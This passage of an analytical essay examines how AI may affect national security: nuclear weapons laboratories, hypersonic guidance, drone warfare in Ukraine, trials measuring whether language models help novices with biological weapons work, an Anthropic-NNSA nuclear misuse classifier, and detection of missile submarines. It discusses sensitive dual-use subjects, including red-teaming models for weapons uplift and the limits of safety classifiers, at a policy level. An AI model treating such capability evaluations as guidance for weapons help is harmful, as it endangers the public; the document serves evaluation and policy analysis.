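The largest American effort so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to connect the government's supercomputers, experimental facilities and scientific data with AI systems. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists all 17 of the department's national laboratories and NNSA as participants. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research and innovation within a decade, as quoted in Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

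This goal is modest compared with some forecasts about AI. If research productivity doubled steadily over ten years, the decade would produce about as much research as 14 years at today's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century of progress in a decade would require about seven times as much progress. Government targets are not forecasts, though, and officials may have chosen one they expected to meet.

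In February 2026, the Department of Energy published 26 scientific and technical challenges for the Genesis Mission. By its own count, it has since selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Sandia National Laboratories announced that it was selected to lead six projects and partner on 17 others. The department hopes that years of materials research for defence and industry could take "a fraction of the time", but these funding awards do not yet show that research has become faster.

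### How far fusion results apply to weapons

Fusion research and weapons research overlap by design. Kustowski and colleagues list maintaining the nuclear stockpile as an application of ignition, alongside clean energy and basic science. The Livermore agent project received money from NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which also supports the simulation of nuclear weapons. The laboratories very likely use surrogate models and agents in their classified work too.

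The main difference is that fusion researchers can check their predictions with new full-scale experiments. The ignition forecast relied on repeated shots, and the facility carries out about ten full-scale fusion experiments a year, each of which could show that the team's model is wrong. Weapons scientists have a large archive of old tests, and AI might extract more from it, but they cannot check a prediction about a new warhead by detonating one.

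AI could make weapons scientists much more productive without making them much more certain about an untested design. A government could trust the simulation anyway or resume explosive testing, and either would be a political decision as much as a technical one. The lack of new tests matters less for small changes to a familiar warhead, where past tests are a good guide.

### Why better designs may not produce more weapons

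One bottleneck in building new American warheads is making the plutonium core, known as a pit. The United States mass-produced pits at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado until 1989 and has made very few since.

To restore production, Congress set legal targets of at least ten pits in 2024, 20 in 2025, 30 in 2026 and 80 in 2030. NNSA officials told Congress in 2021 that they would miss the 2030 target, and the agency did not certify the first pit from the new programme until October 2024. The plan depends on a second plant, in South Carolina, which NNSA does not expect to finish until the 2030s.

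Putting a new pit in each of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile would take 46 years at 80 pits a year, and more than 120 years at 30. Causes of the delay include old buildings, specialised equipment, and the time needed to hire and train people. AI could speed up the safety paperwork, but workers would still have to finish the buildings.

Pit production does not limit every kind of expansion. According to Kristensen and Korda, the United States has about 1,900 undeployed warheads in its stockpile. It could return some of these to missiles and bombers without new pits or help from AI.

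### What AI could change in a mature arsenal

Greater explosive power would add little. The largest American test, in 1954, released about 15 megatons, and no weapon in the present arsenal comes close. As missiles became more accurate, the United States had less use for such large explosions. Against a hardened silo, halving a warhead's miss distance is about as effective as making the explosion eight times larger.

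AI could do more to improve reliability, but the possible gain is limited. If nine in ten weapons would work today, AI could at most make the remaining tenth work, for instance by spotting signs of ageing that inspectors miss. This would hardly affect a retaliatory strike, which is devastating even if some weapons fail. It matters more to a state planning to strike first. If that state assigns one warhead to each of 400 silos and weapon failure is the only risk, 40 silos survive at 90% reliability and 20 survive at 95%.

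Delivery probably has the most room for improvement, because better software can change how a missile navigates or avoids defences without changing the warhead. Software can also improve the systems that choose targets and inform commanders. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams reports that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, and argues that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks.

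### Chinese research on hypersonic flight

Chinese researchers have published openly on AI for hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Its computer must repeatedly predict where the vehicle will come down, and calculating this step by step may be too slow.

In *Multiconstrained Real-Time Entry Guidance Using Deep Neural Networks*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), a mostly Chinese team, addressed this by training a network to predict how far a vehicle would travel from its current state. The guidance software could then skip most of the slow calculation. This is the same idea as the fusion emulator, applied during flight. The team tested the method in simulation. Similar guidance could serve a returning spacecraft as well as a weapon.

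The paper shows that Chinese researchers can apply AI to a real problem in missile guidance, but not that any Chinese missile uses the method. Before the paper appeared, China had spent years flight-testing the DF-17, a missile with a hypersonic glide vehicle, and had displayed it at a parade in October 2019. A news story that credits Chinese AI with a sudden advance in hypersonic weapons is weak evidence that the weapon exists if no paper or test data supports it.

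If AI improves glide vehicles, they could strengthen deterrence as well as threaten it. A vehicle that manoeuvres unpredictably is harder to intercept, which helps a state retaliate against an opponent that has missile defences. If accurate enough, the same vehicle could also attack a silo or a command centre.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The clearest evidence of AI changing battlefield results comes from Ukraine. Pilots steer many of Ukraine's small attack drones by radio, and Russian jamming often breaks the link as the drone approaches its target. Software that recognises and follows the target can then fly the drone the rest of the way without the pilot.

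Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that 10% to 20% of drones hit their targets under manual control, compared with 70% to 80% under autonomous guidance. Units that had needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target could do so with one or two. These are battlefield estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial, and the advantage could shrink as Russian forces adapt.

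If the estimates are even roughly right, putting the software on one drone achieved as much as building several drones without it. This was possible because Ukraine already had the drones. But fielding the software widely took longer than developing it. Bondar reports that Ukraine made nearly two million drones in 2024 but bought only about 10,000 with AI, equal to around half a percent of production.

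AI may also have played a part in Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Ukraine's security service said that drones which lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a planned route. It has not published technical evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how many drones did this or whether it affected the damage. President Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. The drones reached the airfields because Ukrainian agents hid them in trucks and arranged for the trucks to be driven deep into Russia.

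## What AI adds for groups without a state weapons programme

National weapons laboratories already have trained scientists, secret data and factories, so AI mostly helps them do familiar work faster. A terrorist group, or a state seeking its first weapon, still has to acquire these skills. Mitre warned in his Senate testimony that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to non-experts how to develop dangerous weapons. Most research on whether current models can do this concerns biology, where equipment is far cheaper and easier to get than for nuclear weapons.

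### How researchers measure uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main technical term because the word does not specify how a study worked or what effect it estimated. A claim that a model doubles someone's ability means little unless we know who received the help, what they were trying to do, and what they would have used instead. For example, a model can look much more useful when compared with a textbook than with a search engine.

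The cheapest way to assess what AI adds is a question test. The widely used Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices using AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. These scores show that the models have specialist knowledge, and suggest that novices failed to obtain, or did not trust, much of it.

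The novices' score comes from a study in which researchers at Scale AI, an American company, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This is a large effect, but answering correctly on a computer does not show that a novice could make an experiment work.

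In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good that help is. They can spot a subtle error or a worrying insight that a fixed set of questions would miss. But they know what to ask and can tell when the model is wrong, so their success does not show that a novice would succeed.

A randomised trial can test what AI adds by assigning people by chance to work with or without it. If the groups are large enough, any sizeable difference between them is probably due to the AI. The result still depends on the task. In an early trial in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with AI and the internet and some with the internet alone. They found no significant difference between the plans, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Such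 a trial measures the quality of a written plan, not whether anyone could carry it out.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps people do physical laboratory work. Most of the team work at Active Site, a non-profit. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 76 access to the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous biology questions.

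The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. Their five tasks together simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

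Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in one of the more basic tasks, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

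Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical model to make better use of the data. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the success rate by about a quarter, to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

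### Why the trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out

Too few participants succeeded for the main comparison to reveal much. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that participants counted as successful only if they completed three hard tasks in a row, so one or two lucky people could change the result. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

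Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

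The result still surprised people, because experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and whose staff helped run the trial, writes that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, and participants never had to join the steps into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, worked alone and could not ask another person for help. A determined group could take longer and recruit someone with training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions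 and judge the answers.

### Would newer models do better?

Many people took the trial as a sign of the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this interpretation to some extent.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 had used the right materials and method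 in their last attempt, and 12 of those completed the task.

Bad advice from the models seems to explain some of the failures that others had attributed to a lack of practical skill. The success rate for the practical work would be only 21% if 56 people had started it correctly, but it is 41% if 29 did. The 41% is an upper estimate because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway.

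Bad advice is also easier for developers to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written questions better. They suggest a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but they tested the quality of the models' advice and did not run a new laboratory trial with participants.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later, much smaller trial in which 20 people planned how to make a dangerous virus, with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. They did no laboratory work. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one unusual result had a large effect on the averages. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial cannot support this. Comparing two AI models does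 not show how either compares with having no AI, and 20 people are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

Better evidence will probably keep lagging behind new models. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as developing a leading question-based test, and says the harder part was finding people able to run it. Four such people worked on the trial for over a year. METR proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. It also wants trials with teams of experts, who would be harder to recruit and whose work would be harder to judge.

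### What developers report about their own models

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model in less time than a long trial would take. Several have set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with new models, Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

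OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since July 2025, which under its framework means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The classification is partly a precaution. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training, which is a lower standard of proof than showing that someone has received such help.

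Anthropic's own trials suggest that its models have become more useful for planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and an eight-person laboratory trial, reported in 2025, that found no evidence of uplift. In a later trial, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and those using the less capable Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 without it, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

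These results are compatible with the Active Site trial. The Anthropic trials that found large effects tested written plans, whereas Active Site's tested physical work, and some of Anthropic's models were newer. A plan that scores twice as high may still contain an error that would make it fail.

Most of the evidence behind these classifications comes from the companies. A company usually designs the test, chooses the participants and decides what counts as crossing its threshold. It has a commercial reason to find a model safe to release, though it may also gain attention by describing its models as powerful. Outsiders cannot repeat most of these tests because companies withhold details that might help an attacker.

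Governments do some testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on both medical research and preventing misuse. The lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This should give testers more resources, but the lab is not fully independent of AI companies, which could provide up to two-thirds of its funding.

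### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons that nobody has made before. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company gave an early warning about such weapons when they described an experiment with a generative model, a type of AI that proposes new designs. Within hours, the model had suggested tens of thousands of molecules that the researchers' software predicted would be highly toxic, though the researchers made none of them.

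People still cite the experiment as an example of dual use because it showed how easily software built for medicine could be used to design toxic molecules. It did not show that any of the new molecules would work as a weapon. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and some molecules are unstable or very hard to make. A group that cannot make or test any of the candidates gains little from a longer list.

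Manufacturing is a further obstacle. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that producing and delivering a chemical or biological agent on an industrial scale is a separate problem from learning how to make it, and gives the authorities more chances to notice. He worries most about infectious agents, because they could spread by themselves, so the attacker would not need to produce much.

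### Why nuclear weapons need more than knowledge

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in a usable form, so a state has to enrich uranium in a specialised plant, or produce plutonium in a reactor and then separate it from the spent fuel. Both routes need a large and expensive industry.

More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, even though the scientists there were designing the first nuclear bombs.

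In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from public information. In less than three years, they produced a design the laboratory considered credible. Knowledge has become much easier to obtain since then, and a capable AI model might shorten that work a great deal, but a terrorist group would still have to steal or buy fissile material. Guarding existing stocks and keeping accurate records of them therefore protects against nuclear terrorism more than secrecy about weapon design does.

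Unlike a non-state group, a state seeking its first weapon can build the plants it needs. AI could help it train engineers, plan construction and find faults in equipment, which would matter most where experienced people are scarce. But it could not simply copy the American laboratories' use of simulation, because it would have no archive of past explosive tests.

The time saved would again depend on the slowest stage. Suppose a state needed ten years to build a bomb, eight for the plants and fissile material and two for everything else. If the two stages came one after the other, making the second ten times faster would save 1.8 years, while doubling the speed of the first would save four.

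Saving even a modest amount of time could matter, because it would leave other states less time to respond. They may impose sanctions, sabotage the equipment or attack it, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Enrichment plants and reactors are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies and international inspectors can also use AI, for instance to search satellite images and trade records. It is unclear whether AI will help states build these facilities more than it helps others find them.

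### A classifier for nuclear misuse

AI companies have particular difficulty preventing nuclear misuse because much of the information that would help someone build a bomb is secret, so a company may not know which answers are dangerous. Weapons experts know, but they cannot tell the company everything, and the company does not want to share its users' private conversations with them.

Anthropic and NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, developed a way around this and described it in August 2025. After NNSA's experts tested Claude, they gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds. It tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts it had generated, so NNSA never needed to see real users'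 messages.

In these tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts it was meant to catch and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic also reports 96% overall accuracy in preliminary testing. These are good results, but Anthropic measured them on a small set of prompts it had written itself. Finding no false alarms in 300 harmless prompts, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations. When Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East, and it took a further check to recognise them as harmless.

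Nobody has published evidence that the classifier has stopped a weapons project. It protects only the services that use it, and anyone can run a downloadable model without one. It is probably most useful against people who rely on the most capable commercial models and have no nuclear experts of their own.

### Is wider access the greater danger?

Fearon thinks AGI's most worrying effect on national security would be to give more people access to weapons of mass destruction. He considers this a greater danger than the loss of nuclear deterrence, which he finds unlikely. He writes that if AGI enabled people everywhere to make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He expects AGI to widen access to biological and chemical weapons first, but thinks it might also begin to do the same for nuclear weapons, or at least for radiological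 ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

He is slightly less worried about states. A government considering a biological weapon has to fear retaliation, and may be unable to keep its own population from getting sick. Such fears may not restrain a small group with no territory to defend, particularly if its members are willing to die, and even a perfectly secure nuclear arsenal would do little to deter them.

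Others doubt that many groups would take the opportunity. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim suggests first asking why there is so little terrorism. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise to make a biological weapon.

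The disagreement is largely about why such attacks have been rare. If the main reason is that few people have both the motive and the skill, AI could make attacks more common by supplying the skill. If terrorists avoid biological weapons because they are unreliable, AI would have to make the weapons much more dependable before attacks became more common. In the Active Site trial, about 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks after eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, so mid-2025 models had not made the weapons that dependable. But Fearon's argument concerns AGI, and it does not require most groups to succeed, because one successful attack with a contagious pathogen could be a catastrophe.

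Official opinion is closer to Fearon's. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, reports that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern. Fearon also sees some room for cooperation between the United States and China, since such groups would threaten both, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects cooperation to be harder this time because the same AI tools are enormously valuable in medicine and governments would struggle to monitor who was misusing them.

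A group that obtained a biological weapon this way could kill large numbers of people, but it could not disarm a nuclear power. Disarming one would take sensors, missiles and ships on a scale only a large state could build, and submarines at sea would be the hardest targets.

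## Finding and tracking missile submarines

Missile submarines are easy to find in port but difficult to find once they dive. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) assumes that satellites can already spot any boat in harbour, in a repair yard or on the surface.

### Why the sea hides submarines

American missile submarines, each about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Radar can find a ship or an aircraft from far away, but seawater absorbs radio waves almost at once. Light travels further in water but scatters and fades within a few hundred metres at best.

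Sound travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies mostly find submarines by listening. But the sea is noisy, and the noise keeps changing. In the deep central South China Sea, it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia, growing ship traffic has recently been raising the noise by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in its power.

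Submarines have become quieter. Engineers isolate the machinery from the hull so that its vibrations do not reach the water, and they shape propellers to make less noise. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites the accident as a sign of how hard it is for modern submarines to detect each other.

### Listening for submarines

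Passive sonar detects the sounds a submarine makes without emitting any. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American equipment could hear a submarine near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. In their estimates, a ship towing a line of underwater microphones would hear a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and a large array on the seabed would hear it at 5 to 63 km. For a fast submarine, the upper limits rose to 49 km for the ship and 90 km for the seabed array. A crew can therefore make its submarine much harder to hear by slowing down.

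Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Its range is often short. One set of estimates for the Yellow Sea gives 3.5 to 5 km, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. The pulse also warns the submarine, which can hear it from much further away than the sonar can pick up an echo. Navies can partly solve this by placing silent receivers well away from the source, because the submarine can then locate the source but not the receivers.

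### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and sensors can detect this from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers could reach 6 km, which is still a very short range in an ocean. Reaching 6 km would take 216 times the sensitivity needed at 1 km, and Stefanick expects that decoys could easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

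Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces detailed images from a satellite at night and through cloud. It cannot image a submerged submarine, but a moving submarine leaves a wake that sometimes disturbs the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked extensively on this idea from the 1970s. In more recent Chinese simulations, radar could identify a wake in favourable conditions, but the chance fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect them without raising many false alarms, which are a problem for radar searches on land too.

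Lidar fires pulses of laser light and measures the reflections. Pimpale writes that in clear weather some frequencies could reveal submarines within 200 metres of the surface, including stationary ones that leave no wake. Stefanick calculates that a satellite in low orbit, moving at about 7,000 metres a second, would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres across with three of them. According to one published model, each pulse would need about a joule of energy, which implies a 2-kilowatt laser, whereas laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. The laser would cover only a narrow strip of sea under the satellite's path, and clouds would often block the beam. Over the Taiwan Strait, for example, average cloud cover ranges from 50% to nearly 80%.

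### Why one detection is not enough

Suppose one of these methods works and a satellite spots a submarine, then loses it. If the submarine can travel in any direction at speed v, after time t it may be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². The table shows how quickly this area grows at 5 knots (5 nautical miles an hour), a typical quiet speed.

| Time since detection | Furthest distance (nautical miles) | Area to search (square nautical miles) |
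|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 79 |
| 6 hours | 30 | 2,800 |
| 12 hours | 60 | 11,300 |
| 24 hours | 120 | 45,200 |

The area to search grows with the square of the time since the detection, so an attacker who takes twice as long to respond has four times as much sea to search. Stefanick assumes that an attack submarine, the type that hunts ships and other submarines, can search about 200 square kilometres an hour while staying quiet. Six hours after the detection, the area is growing by about 3,200 square kilometres an hour, 16 times as fast as one attack submarine can search it. Aircraft can search faster, but they would have to be nearby and safe from enemy fighters and missiles.

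A disarming strike therefore requires tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date position for every submarine until the weapons arrive. The attacker also has to work out whether each new detection is the same submarine as before, a different one, a whale or a decoy. If the attacker gets this wrong, it may follow a submarine that does not exist and lose the real one.

Stefanick also calculates how long it would take to find submarines without an initial detection. He imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines, which are somewhere in about 3 million square kilometres of sea near their home country. He favours the attacker by assuming that the Americans know which fifth of the area each target is in, always detect anything within 10 km, have no false alarms, and meet no resistance.

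The search would take 63 days if the submarines stayed still. But they can move into water that the hunters have already checked, so finding any particular one with 95% probability would take about 180 days. The chance of finding all five would be about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days (0.95⁵). American submarines patrol an area roughly ten times as large, so a similar search for them would take about ten times as long.

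### Following a submarine with drones

Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and proposes using underwater drones to keep track of them. He thinks the main obstacle is operating the drones without a human pilot, and expects AI to remove it.

Energy may be a harder problem. Chinese naval researchers calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, roughly the 5 knots in the table. At that speed it would run out of energy after about 12 days, whereas a missile submarine can stay submerged for months. If the submarine sped up to 19 km an hour, the drone could follow it for only 560 km, or a little over a day. A small nuclear reactor would solve this, but Stefanick expects a drone with a reactor and enough soundproofing to cost almost as much as an attack submarine.

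Another solution is a relay, in which one drone hands over tracking to the next. The submarine could go anywhere, so a drone would have to be within reach wherever a handover was needed. Stefanick estimates that if drones could signal to each other over 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, and many more would be in repair or in transit. Communication range is the limiting factor, since a signal loud enough to carry 10 km would probably also alert the submarine.

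Satellites could reduce the number of drones needed by directing them to the submarine, but only if the satellites kept detecting it. At 9.3 km an hour, a drone 50 km away would take more than five hours to arrive. Without a new detection, the submarine could by then be anywhere in an area of nearly 7,900 square km.

### What AI can and cannot improve

AI is probably most useful for picking out faint sounds. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar would make submarines easier to detect, a gain he describes as evolutionary rather than revolutionary. AI can also help combine reports from different sensors, choose where to look next, and steer drones around reefs and fishing nets. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*,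 the US Navy's Task Force Ocean project set out to collect ocean data and train AI to track submarines better than people can.

Better software can improve detection from the same data only up to a point. Any detector needs a threshold for deciding that a sound comes from a submarine. Raising the threshold makes the detector miss more quiet submarines, while lowering it causes more false alarms. AI can improve this trade-off by learning what submarines and background noise sound like. But if the submarine is quiet or distant enough, the recording may not contain the information needed to tell them apart. Stefanick reports that the neural networks in published studies still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise.

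He also cites theoretical work showing that, once false alarms become too dense for a given system, its tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better analysis of poor data would not solve this problem, so a superintelligent system would have to design better sensors or get more of them into the right places, including waters that Russia and China defend.

AI also helps the side hiding its submarines. A country can use fixed sensors in its own waters to record background noise continuously, which gives its AI better training data than an intruder could collect. Generative AI could produce convincing fake submarine sounds, although Stefanick thinks this would be only modestly better than playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

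### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

Missile submarines have been vulnerable before. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass through narrow stretches of water, most famously the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, while American submarines could sail straight into the open ocean. Cote (2019) argues that undersea geography partly determines how vulnerable a country's submarines are.

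The US Navy placed long arrays of microphones on the seabed and sent attack submarines to follow Soviet boats from port. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that the navy "could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

This advantage faded for two main reasons. One was that the Soviet Union kept more of its missile submarines in "bastions", seas close to home that its ships, aircraft and attack submarines could defend. The US Navy planned to pursue them there, and said so openly in its 1986 Maritime Strategy. The Hoover Institution describes American submarines pushing into the Soviet Arctic and ultimately putting the Soviet second strike at risk.

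Newer submarines also became much quieter. An attack submarine following another by passive sonar can detect the direction of its target but not the exact distance, so it must manoeuvre to work out the target's position. It can do this reliably only if it can go faster than the target without being heard. American submarines could do that against noisy Soviet submarines, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. In 2021 an American general described Russia's latest attack submarines as nearly as quiet as American ones, and US naval intelligence has judged Russia's newest missile submarines to be only slightly noisier than those Russian attack submarines.

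China's submarines are probably noisier, but James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the moment it left on patrol. That would take many attack submarines, and the navy had about 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. In a war over Taiwan, it would also need them to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

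During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines for years, but it had the combined advantages of noisy targets, favourable geography and a large fleet.

### Decoys, jamming and protected home waters

Russia and China still rely on bastions. Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and nearby waters. Defenders have many advantages there. They can use active sonar freely because they do not need to hide, and they can lay mines, recharge drones from the shore and keep enemy aircraft away.

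A hunter also risks being found while it searches. Suppose that it would find its target at an average rate of b per day, and that the defenders would find the hunter at a rate of a per day. The chance that the defenders succeed first is:

P = a / (a + b)

If the hunter would need 60 days on average to find the missile submarine, and the defenders would need 20 to find the hunter, the defenders have a three-in-four chance of succeeding first. They can improve those odds by adding sensors. If the hunter does find the submarine, the submarine can use a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing", in which it passes a known group of sensors so that they detect whatever is following it.

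Decoys make the search longer because the hunter has to investigate each one. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km, though nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works. Defenders can also jam sonar, cut the cables that connect seabed sensors, and feed false images to radar satellites. Fooling a satellite is difficult because the jammer needs to know the satellite's position very precisely.

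American missile submarines rely mainly on the size of the ocean and their own silence to avoid detection. An enemy would need a vast network of satellites or underwater sensors to watch their whole patrol area. The United States would probably see that network being built and could prepare to deceive it.

### Three forecasts

Predictions that the oceans will become transparent have a long history. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes bouts of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2015 Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* reported that new sensors and big-data computing were making submarines much easier to detect. Richard (2016), in *The Mirage of A Transparent Ocean*, complained that this had been "the next big thing" for decades, though as the US Navy's director of undersea warfare at the time, he had reasons to defend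 submarines. But in 2026 Sanchez still found only gradual progress.

The most pessimistic academic forecast comes from the Australian National University. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) concluded that science and technology would probably make the seas transparent over the next three decades. It forecast that by the 2050s, progress in hiding submarines would only reduce the probability of detection from "very likely" to "likely".

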